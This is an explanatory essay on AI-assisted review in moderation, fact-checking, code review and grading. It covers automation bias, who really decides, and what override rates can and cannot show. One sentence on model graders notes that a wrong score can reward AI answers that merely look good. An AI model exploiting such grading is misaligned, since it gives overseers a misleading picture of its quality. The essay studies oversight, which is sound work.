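# When AI-Assisted Review Becomes the AI's Decision

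## How a model's verdict enters human review

In AI-assisted review, an AI model evaluates an item first, and a person then confirms or changes its conclusion. Social media companies moderate posts this way. Fact-checkers use versions of it to verify claims, software teams to inspect code, and AI developers to grade what their models write. The model's conclusion is its *verdict*. The *reviewer* is the person who is supposed to check the verdict and has the power to change it. An *override* is a final decision by the reviewer that differs from the verdict.

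Suppose a post claims that a city has stopped testing its drinking water for lead. A model marks the post "false, 92% confident" and puts it in a queue. A reviewer opens the post, sees the label, a paragraph of reasoning and two links, and clicks "confirm". The platform attaches a warning to the post and logs the decision as human.

If the reviewer opened the links, weighed them and would have overridden the model had they pointed the other way, the model gave *decision support*, which is help that informs a person who still forms the judgment. If the reviewer would have clicked "confirm" whatever the links contained, the decision was a *delegated judgment*, because the model's verdict determined the outcome and the reviewer only approved it. The log entry is identical in both cases, and philosophers and lawyers have proposed several tests for telling them apart.

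### Before the click

By the time a reviewer sees a post, the model has already gone through several steps. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) describe one such pipeline, which they built at Google DeepMind to check the factual accuracy of AI-written sentences. Their model splits a sentence into claims, searches the web for evidence on each, selects quotations, uses them to reason about each claim, and then rates the claims and the sentence as a whole. The researchers run the model 50 times on the same sentence, discard badly formatted answers, and take the most common rating as the verdict. The confidence figure is the share of the remaining answers that agree with that verdict.

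By that method, "92% confident" would mean that the model called the post false in 46 of 50 runs. The score measures how consistently the model answers. It can show how often the model is right only after someone has compared such scores with known answers. Jain and colleagues did this and found a fairly good match. A reviewer who sees only a percentage can't tell whether anyone has made that comparison.

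Errors in one step also affect later steps. If the search misses the water utility's own notice, the model selects quotations, reasons and reaches a verdict without it, and a reviewer who reads only the supplied evidence will find it consistent.

Most working systems have an even earlier step, which is choosing the items to review. In *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025), the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact describes tools that process about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday. Models label each claim and score it for "checkworthiness", and the fact-checkers see the highest-scoring claims each morning. Full Fact (2025) explains elsewhere that its staff can go through only "a tiny fraction" of what politicians, newspapers and social media users put out. A low score is therefore also a kind of verdict, that the claim isn't worth a person's time, and usually nobody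 confirms it. Full Fact mitigates this by letting its checkers search everything the tools monitor, so they can still find a low-ranked claim if they look for it.

Selection is harder to avoid at a large platform. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, orders its human review queue by how severe the potential harm is, how fast a post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. When a user reports a post that Meta's technology can analyse, the technology will "automatically take action—or not". If the model finds nothing wrong, a human reviewer may never look at the reported post. In 2023 Facebook was telling some users that it had too many reports to review theirs, according to Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023).

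People choose the thresholds. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg's January 2025 announcement that Meta would aim its filters at illegal and high-severity violations, wait for a user's report before acting on lesser ones, and require "much higher confidence" before removing anything. The same prediction could therefore lead to a post's removal under the old policy and to no action under the new one. But executives choose a threshold once for millions of posts, without looking at each post that falls below it. Those posts are also not counted in the *override rate*, the share of verdicts shown to reviewers that they change.

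### Four kinds of review, four kinds of damage

Fact-checking organisations differ over how much of their process to hand to AI. *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026) reports that they increasingly use generative AI in verification itself, whereas Full Fact wrote in February 2025 that it never asks a model whether a claim is true, because it said no model could answer reliably. That reason is weaker now because the model of Jain and colleagues matched expert-quality labels on 87.7% of sentences, against 75.1% for the average paid online rater, though those raters were not professional fact-checkers. An undetected error either leaves a false claim uncorrected or leads an organisation whose value depends on its accuracy to publish a false correction.

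Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a content moderation process in which one model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate enforcement system then deletes the post, shows it to fewer people or sends it to a review team. A missed error silences someone who broke no rule or leaves harmful material up. The error can also be repeated on other posts, because Meta's technology acts on near-copies of posts already found to break the rules and learns from each reviewer's decision.

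In code review, a developer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and colleagues inspect it before it joins the main code. GitHub's AI tool Copilot can now comment on the change first, grading each comment as high, medium or low severity. A defect that nobody notices ends up in running software, but smaller mistakes can also do damage during the review. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), which proposes a chain of AI agents for this work, describes a hypothetical case in which one agent links a change to the wrong problem report and the developer approves the link without reading it. The wrong link leads to a misleading summary, which in turn leads to the choice of human reviewers with the wrong expertise.

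Grading AI outputs is the least visible of the four. An AI model called a *model grader* first scores the answers of AI systems, and people check some of the scores. Developers then train on the results, so a wrong score can reward answers that merely look good, as Jain and colleagues warn. No author appeals and no customer reports a bug, so the mistake goes into the next model.

### Who has to act for the verdict to stand

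These systems also differ in what happens if the reviewer does nothing. Under decision support, the model's verdict has no effect until a person decides. Copilot works this way by default, since its comments do not count toward the approvals a change needs.

In other systems the model decides and a person can intervene. Meta removes millions of posts and accounts a day, mostly automatically and often before anyone has seen them, according to its *How technology detects violations*. Users can then appeal. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, updated in March 2026, describes a phased move to "AI-first enforcement" wherever new systems consistently beat the existing ones in tests, though people will still make the most complex and high-impact decisions, such as the final ruling on an appeal against a disabled account. Under this arrangement, the model's verdict stands unless somebody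 has the time, knowledge and motive to contest it.

*Confidence-based routing* lets the model decide the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to people. Jain and colleagues set the dividing line at a confidence of 0.62. Of their 1,918 test sentences, 280 fell at or below it. On those, the model was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote of the human raters was right 71.3% of the time, so the routing sent people cases that they judged more accurately than the model. It would not have sent them the post about the city's water. The model's confidence was 92%, so its verdict would have taken effect without review, and no reviewer could have caught it if it was wrong.

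A model's verdict can go from advice to a vote without any change in the model. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains that every Copilot review since September 2026 has included an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve, and that an administrator can let Copilot submit an approval that counts towards the required number, for the whole repository or only for chosen files. The option is off by default. Switching it on leaves a trace in the settings, but there is no such trace when reviewers keep their formal power to decide and gradually stop checking.

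### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated cue, or on the absence of one, instead of checking other available information. Psychologists were studying it in aircraft cockpits decades before language models. *Automation Bias*, a study of airline-type cockpits by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes the cue as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking". The bias leads to errors of *commission*, in which a person follows a wrong cue, such as when a reviewer confirms a wrong "false" label. It also leads to errors of *omission*, in which a person misses something because there was no cue, such as when a moderator scrolls past a threat because the system did not highlight it.

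The best-known measurement comes from *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). In the experiment, 80 students used a simple flight simulator. Each had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and four gauges. They also had to press the right button when the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge went into the red. There were 100 such events over eight flights. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map never would.

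*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the project, gives detailed results for the twelve events on which the aid was wrong. The aid failed to announce six of them. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six (41%), while students without one missed 0.18 (3%). On the other six, the aid recommended something the instruments contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times (65%). All but one student did so at least once. The students underrated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%, so blind faith is not an obvious explanation.

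The students with the aid did better overall, which the usual retelling leaves out. They responded correctly to 88.67 events out of 100, against 83.68 for the others. They gave about eleven more correct responses where the aid was right and about six fewer where it was wrong. Anyone defending AI-assisted review can fairly cite this experiment. The evidence against such review is narrower but more serious for oversight, because performance fell sharply where the aid was wrong, and those are the items for which one would want a human check.

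Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment in which pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco. When a warning system falsely reported an engine fire, virtually all of them shut an engine down, although the experimenters had reminded them of five other signs of fire to look for. Afterwards, the same pilots wrote in a questionnaire that the warning alone was not enough to act on.

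The obvious remedies didn't do much either. In a follow-up with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs, Skitka found that a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error. Telling people to verify every recommendation did not help, and neither did showing the word "Verify" on the screen. Teaching them about automation bias beforehand cut the number of wrong recommendations they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it did not affect what they missed when the aid gave no alert.

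In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue that an error counts as automation bias only if the person could have consulted contrary evidence. They call the bias weak when people never consult that evidence and strong when they know of it and defer to the machine anyway. Errors caused by an unreasonable workload fall outside the concept. If a moderator has five seconds per post and no links to open, whoever designed the queue has already delegated the judgment to the model, and the moderator is not biased in this sense.

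The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the bias found in cockpits persists with AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, and that its size and duration vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. It also notes that researchers have little access to records of real use. Its main example is an experiment in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), in which 2,784 online workers checked carbon emission figures that an AI had supposedly read from company tables. Workers who had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's let more wrong figures through than the others.

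The effect was modest, though. The same workers also rejected fewer correct figures, and their accuracy was no worse (68%, against 66% for the rest). The kind of error mattered far more. Workers caught 82% of misspelt numbers but only 31% of errors they couldn't recognise without understanding the reporting rules.

### Relying too much and too little

*Over-reliance* on a model means following a wrong output and doing worse than one would have done alone, and *under-reliance* means failing to use a correct output. Following a model is therefore not in itself a fault. Establishing over-reliance requires knowing what the person would have decided unaided. Skitka and colleagues used a comparison group without the aid, while *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in which medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, used each expert's own first estimate. In 560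 assessments with AI support, the experts switched sides of a 25% cut-off to agree with the AI 67 times, and in 38 of those they replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560). The 560 assessments include every case in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the rate among cases where such a switch was possible must be higher.

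When reviewers accept fewer of a model's wrong answers, they also tend to reject more of its correct ones. In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, people with a low opinion of AI did both, and were more accurate overall. But four of the seven AI answers that counted towards the score were wrong, a far higher error rate than anyone would accept in a deployed model.

A sceptical reviewer can be more or less accurate than a trusting one, depending on how often the model is wrong. In a hypothetical example, the sceptical reviewer catches 80% of wrong verdicts and wrongly rejects 20% of right ones, while the trusting reviewer catches 50% and wrongly rejects 5%. If four in seven verdicts are wrong, the sceptical reviewer is right 80% of the time and the trusting reviewer 69%. If six in a hundred are wrong, the sceptical reviewer is still right 80% of the time, but the trusting reviewer is right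 92% of the time despite missing half of the model's mistakes.

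## What would make the decision the reviewer's own

If the model is wrong six times in a hundred, a reviewer who confirmed every verdict without reading anything would be right 94% of the time, more often than either the sceptical reviewer or the trusting one. Accuracy therefore can't show whose decision it was. Economists, engineers, philosophers and psychologists have offered other tests, which lead to different conclusions about the person who clicked "confirm" on the post about the city's water.

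### The right to say no

One answer is that a decision belongs to whoever has the power to reject it. The reviewer of the water post could have rejected the "false" label but let it stand. On this view, that made the decision the reviewer's, just as an editor who prints an article without reading it has still chosen to print it. This view is practical because the person who wrote the post needs someone with the power to remove the warning, and anyone can check who has that power.

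A person can have the right to decide but very little control over the decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over decisions *real authority*. They observe that shareholders have limited control over a company's board, that top executives may dominate the board, and that these executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose.

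In their model, a subordinate proposes a project and a boss can overrule him. The boss has probability *E* of learning enough to judge the options, and the subordinate has probability *e*. An informed boss picks the project she prefers. An uninformed boss accepts the proposal, because the subordinate's aims overlap with hers and she might pick something worse on her own. The subordinate's proposal therefore goes through unexamined with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. If a reviewer looks into one post in ten and the AI gives a verdict on every post, *E* is 0.1 and *e* is 1. The reviewer then has formal authority over all the posts, but the AI has real authority over 90% of them.

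The same equations show why a sensible reviewer might look into so few. Let *B* be the value of a right decision and, in the simplest version, let *α* be the probability that the proposal is the one the boss would have chosen. Ignoring the effort of checking, her expected gain is *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*. Raising *E* from 0 to 1 adds *B*(1 − *eα*). If the model always returns a verdict, checking adds 0.30*B* per post when the model is right 70% of the time, but only 0.06*B* when it is right 94% of the time. Checking takes as long in both cases, so reviewers have less reason to do it as the model improves, even if they have no automation bias.

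Overload and urgency also shift real authority to the subordinate. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors and outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to approve what is in front of them if they get involved only when the documents arrive. A reviewer who first sees the water post with a verdict already on it is in much the same position. In their model, the boss gets some benefit from losing control, because subordinates put more effort into finding good projects when they don't expect her to overrule them. A platform that loses control to an AI model doesn't get this benefit, because the AI doesn't search harder when reviewers leave it alone.

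### Where the machine stops

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separate four functions that a machine can take over to varying degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. They wrote for engineers deciding what to automate, but their division suggests where a reviewer's decision becomes the machine's. A machine that finds documents about the city's water and picks out the relevant passages supports the reviewer, but if it also chooses "false", it has taken over the judgment.

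By this standard the model had decided about the water post before the reviewer opened it. The platform could have avoided that by showing the links and quotations without the label. Some evidence supports drawing the line here. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey report that automation bias tends to increase when an aid recommends a specific action instead of only supporting analysis.

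The standard is flawed because it describes only the machine's work. A reviewer who reads both links, looks up the utility's latest test results and then agrees with the label has also made a choice, but that effort doesn't count under this standard.

Removing the label doesn't guarantee an independent judgment either. If the search missed a notice in which the utility suspended its tests, the reviewer will probably arrive at "false" without any label. The wording of the claim can also settle the outcome. If the city still tests water at the treatment plant but has stopped testing it at household taps, the claim is false when the model restates the post as "the city no longer tests for lead anywhere" and true when it restates the post as "the city no longer tests tap water for lead." Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues more generally that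 AI systems help define what a decision is about before anyone makes it, for example by turning a person's need into a predicted cost.

### Advice and authority

A driver who hears from a friend that the bridge is slow weighs this against the length of the detour, but turns off at once if a police officer closes the bridge. In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues that advice is one more reason to weigh with the rest, whereas an authority's directive replaces some of the reasons the driver would otherwise have weighed.

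A verdict of "false" is more like a doctor's diagnosis than an order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a diagnosis as an example of *theoretical authority*, a judgment that provides a reason to believe something. But a diagnosis can lead someone to disregard other reasons, just as an order can. A reviewer of the water post who reads the links, finds them unclear and lets the model's 92% tip the balance has used the verdict as advice. If the label instead makes the links seem irrelevant, the reviewer has treated the model as an authority and delegated the judgment.

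Deferring to a model can be reasonable. Himma explains in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right* that Raz's usual justification for authority is that people comply better with the reasons that apply to them by accepting the authority's directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Jain and colleagues' model seems to meet that condition. It was more accurate than the average paid rater, so a typical rater who wanted to be right should have deferred to it. But its authority did not extend to the sentences it was least confident about, because the raters' majority vote was right more often on those.

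Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system clearly outperforms people on tasks they can't verify. They object to it in decisions with grave consequences, where they think a person must justify the outcome with reasons about the case itself, not just the system's general reliability. They find an error by a deferential reviewer more troubling than the same error by a system with explicit power to decide, because the reviewer was there to exercise judgment. This argument draws on debates about autonomous weapons and has less force for a warning label on a post. A platform whose model outperforms its reviewers on such labels could automate the decision and disclose that it has done so.

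### What would have changed the decision

Reviewers may not know whether the model's label or the links persuaded them. A counterfactual test avoids this problem. If the model had labelled the same post "accurate", with the same links, would the reviewer have confirmed that label too? If so, the label determined the outcome.

But good advice also changes outcomes. A patient might not have had an operation if a surgeon hadn't recommended it, yet the decision was still the patient's. Courts have faced the same problem. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a defendant's risk score at sentencing as long as the score did not determine the sentence. Ben Green (2021), a critic of policies that require human oversight, points out that a risk score is pointless if it never alters a sentence, but that whenever it does alter one, it has made the difference in that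 case.

But advice leaves the reviewer open to contrary evidence. A second test keeps the label "false" and changes the links, so that one of them leads to a notice suspending the lead tests. A reviewer who would now override the model was taking advice, even if a different label would also have changed the original decision. A reviewer who would confirm "false" despite the notice, and would have confirmed "accurate" with the original links, was following the label alone. A reviewer who would decide the same way after either change has a fixed opinion about posts of this kind, and is independent of the model but isn't reviewing the evidence.

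Anyone who applies this test has to specify how strong the contrary evidence must be and how easy to find. A reviewer who would override the model only after the mayor publicly admitted that the tests had stopped is not much of a check, and one who reads only the supplied links depends on the model's search to find contrary evidence.

Lumbroso (2026) argues in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* that the record of every consequential choice should include a counterfactual, the condition under which the choice would have been different. A note on the water post might read: "Confirmed. The utility's page lists lead tests up to last month. I would have rejected the label if the latest results were more than a year old." A colleague can then give the reviewer a similar case with old results and see whether the note predicts the decision. If the note were only "confirmed", an outsider couldn't tell whether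 the reviewer had assessed the label or approved it automatically.

People can make up such a condition afterwards, but Lumbroso argues that a made-up one can fail a check. The proposal comes from work with AI agents that write software. Lumbroso tried it on his own projects, which he presents as illustrations, so they don't show whether moderators with hundreds of posts a day could keep such notes.

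### What a reviewer needs

No reviewer can respond to evidence without the means to do so. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk and derive four conditions for it to work:

- *Causal power:* the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access:* the person knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and how to prevent it.
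- *Self-control:* the person can decide on any available course of action and carry it out.
- *Fitting intentions:* the person wants to do the job properly.

For the water post, causal power means that clicking "reject" stops the warning. Sterz and colleagues call a control that makes no difference, such as a broken stop button, a *pseudo-option*. An unattractive option still counts, so a reviewer whose manager dislikes overrides has causal power. Epistemic access requires time to open the links and some idea of what the platform means by "false". The self-control condition is not met if the work is too dull for an ordinary person to keep paying attention, and the intentions condition is not met if the reviewer only wants to clear the queue.

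Some measures help with one condition and harm another. If reviewers have to file a report after every override, they may look more carefully, or they may confirm verdicts they know are wrong because they doubt they could justify a change. Reviewers who do override the AI may also oversee it badly. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist official who overrides an admissions system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Lumbroso describes a study of felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges' departures from identical risk scores followed racial patterns. The judges did not have to record their reasons, and the pattern became visible only when economists analysed the decisions together.

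Sterz and colleagues also treat causal power, epistemic access and self-control as the conditions for moral responsibility. A reviewer who has five seconds per post and cannot learn enough in that time is not responsible for the wrong label, even though their name is in the log, but the platform that set the pace may well be responsible.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) draws on this work when it defines human oversight as actively monitoring a system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the four conditions to job design and recommends stimulating tasks and autonomy to sustain attention. Sterz and colleagues leave open how much knowledge or power is enough, because a factory robot and an admissions tool need different kinds of supervision. Without a fixed threshold, however, a platform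 can declare its own reviewers effective enough.

### Reviewers who don't look, and reviewers who look and defer

A reviewer can have the time, the knowledge and a working "reject" button and still add nothing to the decision. In the weak form of automation bias, the reviewer never opens the links, which Jovchevski and colleagues regard as negligence. In the strong form, the reviewer reads that the utility has suspended its tests but still confirms the model's "false" label, which they regard as misplaced trust. They count evidence as accessible only if someone with the expertise the job requires could recognise, with reasonable effort, that it contradicts the label.

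Their example of weak bias is an experiment by Lyell and colleagues, in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice from the system led to 33.3% more errors of omission and 65.8% more errors of commission than no advice. Students made the errors of commission partly because they looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

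They cite a trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues as evidence of strong bias. Players judged from a partner's record whether that partner would cooperate, and some then received advice. Among players who had judged cooperation very unlikely, 6% cooperated without advice, compared with 44% when advice to cooperate was labeled as coming from an AI. Advice labeled as coming from an expert had no significant effect.

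Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system's real performance warrants, however confident the person is. This answers the objection that people who change their minds in this way are simply unsure of themselves and are right to follow a better judge. In their example, a loan officer tentatively judges a small-business applicant creditworthy but defers to the scoring system's "high risk" label, despite knowing that the system has data on too few people with irregular incomes.

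The loan example is convincing because the officer knows of a specific flaw that affects this applicant. The medical experts who estimated tumour cells had no such warning. When they switched to the AI's side, they introduced a mistake more often than they corrected one, so on balance they trusted it too much. But that became clear only afterwards, and it doesn't show that any particular expert was unreasonable.

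People sometimes defer to a tool for reasons that have little to do with trust. In a survey that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk-assessment tools were reliable but preferred to use them because the tools reduced the personal and professional risk of a decision. American doctors who depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, a system used in prescribing, may be flagged as "overprescribers". A content reviewer who has to justify overrides but not confirmations is under similar pressure, so training that reviewer to be less trusting would do little good.

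### The case against relying on reviewers

Green thinks that improving the reviewer's position may be the wrong goal. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green examines 41 policies and finds that people generally can't do the oversight they require. By relying on that oversight anyway, the policies legitimise algorithms that governments should have questioned more closely. This gives the public a false sense of security and lets vendors and agencies blame the person who approved the result.

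A platform could use the reviewer of the water post in this way. If it knows that its model often misjudges claims about local services, it could stop labelling such posts. Or it could keep labelling them and add a reviewer with a "reject" button and a few seconds per post. The labels would hardly improve, but the platform could tell complainants that a person had approved each one. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* makes a related complaint that public agencies may keep a person in the process while eroding the practical conditions that person needs to exercise judgment.

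This is a strong objection to formal authority as a safeguard, since a platform can easily add a "reject" button. It is weaker against the counterfactual test, which a platform passes only if its reviewers do respond to contrary evidence. Even then, reviewers correct one post at a time, and they can't repair a system that was designed to answer the wrong question or that nobody should have built.

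Sterz and colleagues regard the evidence on oversight as mixed, because operators have caught errors by automated systems in some settings and researchers are learning which designs help. In one such design, the system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed minimum probability. If the set has only one answer, the system accepts it. Otherwise a person chooses from the set, and people who choose this way are more accurate on certain tasks.

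Green could welcome these results. Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and then get public, democratic approval before adopting it. The dispute is therefore largely about who has to prove what, and when. People did so badly in the cockpit experiments when the aid was wrong that it seems fair to ask for the proof before deployment.

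Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, accepts that a lone reviewer is unreliable but thinks the critics and the regulators both look at too small a group, because good oversight also depends on relationships among reviewers, between reviewers and developers, and with the people the decisions affect. A moderator might ask a colleague who knows the city, and a developer who hears of repeated mistakes can change the model. Banks worries that confident AI output gives professionals less reason to consult each other.

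Skitka's experiment with two-person crews counts against the simplest version of this idea, because adding a second person did not reduce either kind of error. But the second person looked at the same screen and could not change the aid. A developer can change it, so a network of the kind Banks describes might achieve more than a second observer.

People disagree partly about what oversight is for. Goldenfein (2026), in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, lists several goals from the literature, including better performance, respect for human agency and clear responsibility, and notes that their value is hard to demonstrate. A reviewer who doesn't make labels more accurate is a waste of money if accuracy is all the platform wants. But if the platform also wants somebody who can answer for the label on the water post, it needs more than accuracy figures to decide whether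 to keep the reviewer.

### What can be measured

Anyone with access to the platform's settings can see who has formal authority, and the reviewer's screen shows at which stage the model stops. But these facts are the same for a reviewer who checked the water post and one who would have confirmed anything.

An experiment can distinguish between those two people. A platform can randomly switch the verdict on otherwise identical items and compare the reviewers' decisions. It can also include a *seeded error*, an item whose verdict it knows to be wrong, and see whether reviewers catch it when the contrary evidence is one click away. Logs of opened links help to detect weak automation bias, although opening a link doesn't prove that the reviewer read the page. To detect strong automation bias, the platform also needs a record of what the reviewer thought before seeing the verdict.

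Testers can partly measure the capacity conditions by checking whether an override takes effect, timing the reviews and quizzing reviewers on the rules. Researchers have also asked people how they experience the role. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than participants with one. Such answers measure how informed people feel, which may differ from how informed they are.

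Raz's distinction is the hardest to measure, because it depends on which reasons led to the reviewer's decision. People's own accounts of their reasons are unreliable, as the pilots' answers after the false fire warning showed.

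## What an override rate can and cannot show

Most review systems already log both the model's verdict and the final decision, so the override rate is easy to compute. But a low rate can result from either an accurate model or inattentive reviewers. Suppose one platform's model is right 99.5% of the time and its reviewers catch every mistake. They override 0.5% of verdicts, and every final decision is right. Another platform's model is right 90% of the time, and its reviewers catch one mistake in twenty and change nothing else. They also override 0.5% of verdicts, but 9.5% of their final decisions are wrong.

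### Two reviewers who override 5%

A model gives 1,000 yes-or-no verdicts, and 950 are right. Reviewer A changes 50 verdicts, of which 30 were wrong and 20 were right. Reviewer B also changes 50 but picks them at random, so on average 2.5 of them were wrong and 47.5 were right.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | No reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% | – |
| Wrong verdicts caught | 30 of 50 (60%) | 2.5 of 50 (5%) | 0 |
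| Right verdicts spoiled | 20 of 950 (2.1%) | 47.5 of 950 (5%) | 0 |
| Final accuracy | 96.0% | 90.5% | 95.0% |

Let *a* be the model's accuracy, *c* the share of wrong verdicts that the reviewer catches, and *s* the share of right verdicts that the reviewer spoils. Then:

override rate = (1 − *a*)*c* + *as*

final accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*)*c* − *as*

The override rate is the errors caught plus the errors introduced, while the change in accuracy is the errors caught minus the errors introduced. A reviewer therefore adds accuracy only when (1 − *a*)*c* > *as*, or equivalently when *c*/*s* > *a*/(1 − *a*). If the model is right 95% of the time, the reviewer's catch rate has to be more than 19 times the spoil rate. Reviewer A meets this condition, with a catch rate 28.5 times the spoil rate, but Reviewer B does not, because the two rates are equal.

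A reviewer has to meet a higher standard to improve on a more accurate model. If Reviewer A's two rates stayed the same, A would lower accuracy once the model was right more than about 96.6% of the time.

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) derives the range of final accuracy possible at a given override rate. With a 95% accurate model and 5% overrides, final accuracy can be anywhere between 90% and 100%. Reviewers who can't tell right verdicts from wrong ones will not beat the model on average. Those who override more than twice the model's error rate (here, more than 10%) always do worse than the model, because even if they correct every mistake, they spoil more right verdicts than they fix wrong ones. A very high override rate is therefore easier to interpret than a low one, provided somebody knows how accurate the model is.

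If the platform also has the final accuracy, it can use totals to calculate what share of the changes were corrections and what share were mistakes. Reviewer A changed 50 decisions and ended with 10 more correct than the model had, so 30 changes must have been corrections and 20 mistakes. This works only for yes-or-no verdicts, because with three or more labels a reviewer can replace one wrong label with another.

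Final accuracy on its own is no better a measure than the override rate. In a hypothetical case from Schoeffer and colleagues, a model is right 70% of the time, and two kinds of explanation each raise final accuracy from 50% to 60%. With the first kind, people follow only 30% of the model's verdicts, all of them correct. With the second, they follow 90%, and every override replaces a correct verdict with a wrong one.

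### Noticing errors and being willing to override

Reviewers can let errors through because they don't notice them or because they need a lot of evidence before they will contradict the model. Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, can be used to separate these causes. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to reviewing. *Sensitivity*, written *d*′, is how well the reviewer can tell flawed work from sound work. The *criterion*, a measure of response bias, is how much evidence of a problem the reviewer needs before rejecting the work.

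The share of wrong verdicts caught is the theory's hit rate, and the share of right verdicts spoiled is its false-alarm rate. The usual version of the theory assumes that the reviewer's impressions of flawed and sound items follow two bell curves of equal width. In that case:

*d*′ = *z*(*c*) − *z*(*s*)

criterion = −½ [*z*(*c*) + *z*(*s*)]

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 97.5% becomes 1.96. Reviewer A has a sensitivity of about 2.3 and a criterion of 0.9, while Reviewer B has a sensitivity of 0 and a criterion of 1.6. B is less likely than A to override a wrong verdict, and matches A's override rate only by overriding more of the right ones.

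On these assumptions, A would be more accurate with fewer overrides. With the same sensitivity and the criterion that maximizes accuracy, A would catch about 22 wrong verdicts instead of 30 but overturn only 7 right ones instead of 20. The override rate would fall to 2.9% and final accuracy would rise to 96.5%. A platform might still prefer A's present habits, because the eight extra catches outweigh the thirteen extra mistakes if letting a wrong verdict through does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as overturning a right one.

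*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly divides lost performance into loss from relying on the model too much or too little and loss from failing to tell its good advice from its bad. A loses half a percentage point in the first way, by overriding too readily. The paper also warns against treating distance from an ideal level of reliance as a measure of harm. If the person and the model are equally accurate and nothing indicates which is right about a particular item, following the model always, never or half the time gives the same result.

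*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) illustrates why overrides of right and wrong advice should be counted separately. The experiment found no sign that adding written explanations to AI advice helped people tell right advice from wrong, even though it raised the share of appropriate responses (right advice followed or wrong advice overridden) by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. People overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without.

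### What the reviewer thought beforehand

Reviewer A let 20 wrong verdicts through. A may have read the evidence on those items and reached the same wrong conclusion as the model, or may have had the right answer and given it up. Only a judgment recorded before the verdict appears can distinguish the two. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, build two measures on such a record:

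- *Relative self-reliance* (RSR): among items where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share on which the person kept the right answer.
- *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR): among items where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share on which the person switched to the right answer.

Both measures leave out every item on which the person and the AI agreed from the start. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also notes that nobody can infer reliance from those items, because the person would have given the same answer without the AI. RSR has the denominator that was missing from the 7% automation bias rate reported in the study of tumour-cell estimates.

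These measures break the catch rate into skill and resistance. Let *g* be the share of wrong verdicts on which the reviewer's first judgment is right. If reviewers never abandon a judgment that the model shares, then *c* = *g* × RSR. Reviewer A's 60% could come from judging 30 of the 50 items correctly and holding firm on all of them, or from judging 48 correctly and giving way on 18. In the first case A needs training or better evidence. In the second A already knows enough but drops correct judgments after seeing the model's verdict. Under the same assumption, *s* is the share of right verdicts on which the reviewer's first judgment is wrong, multiplied by (1 − RAIR).

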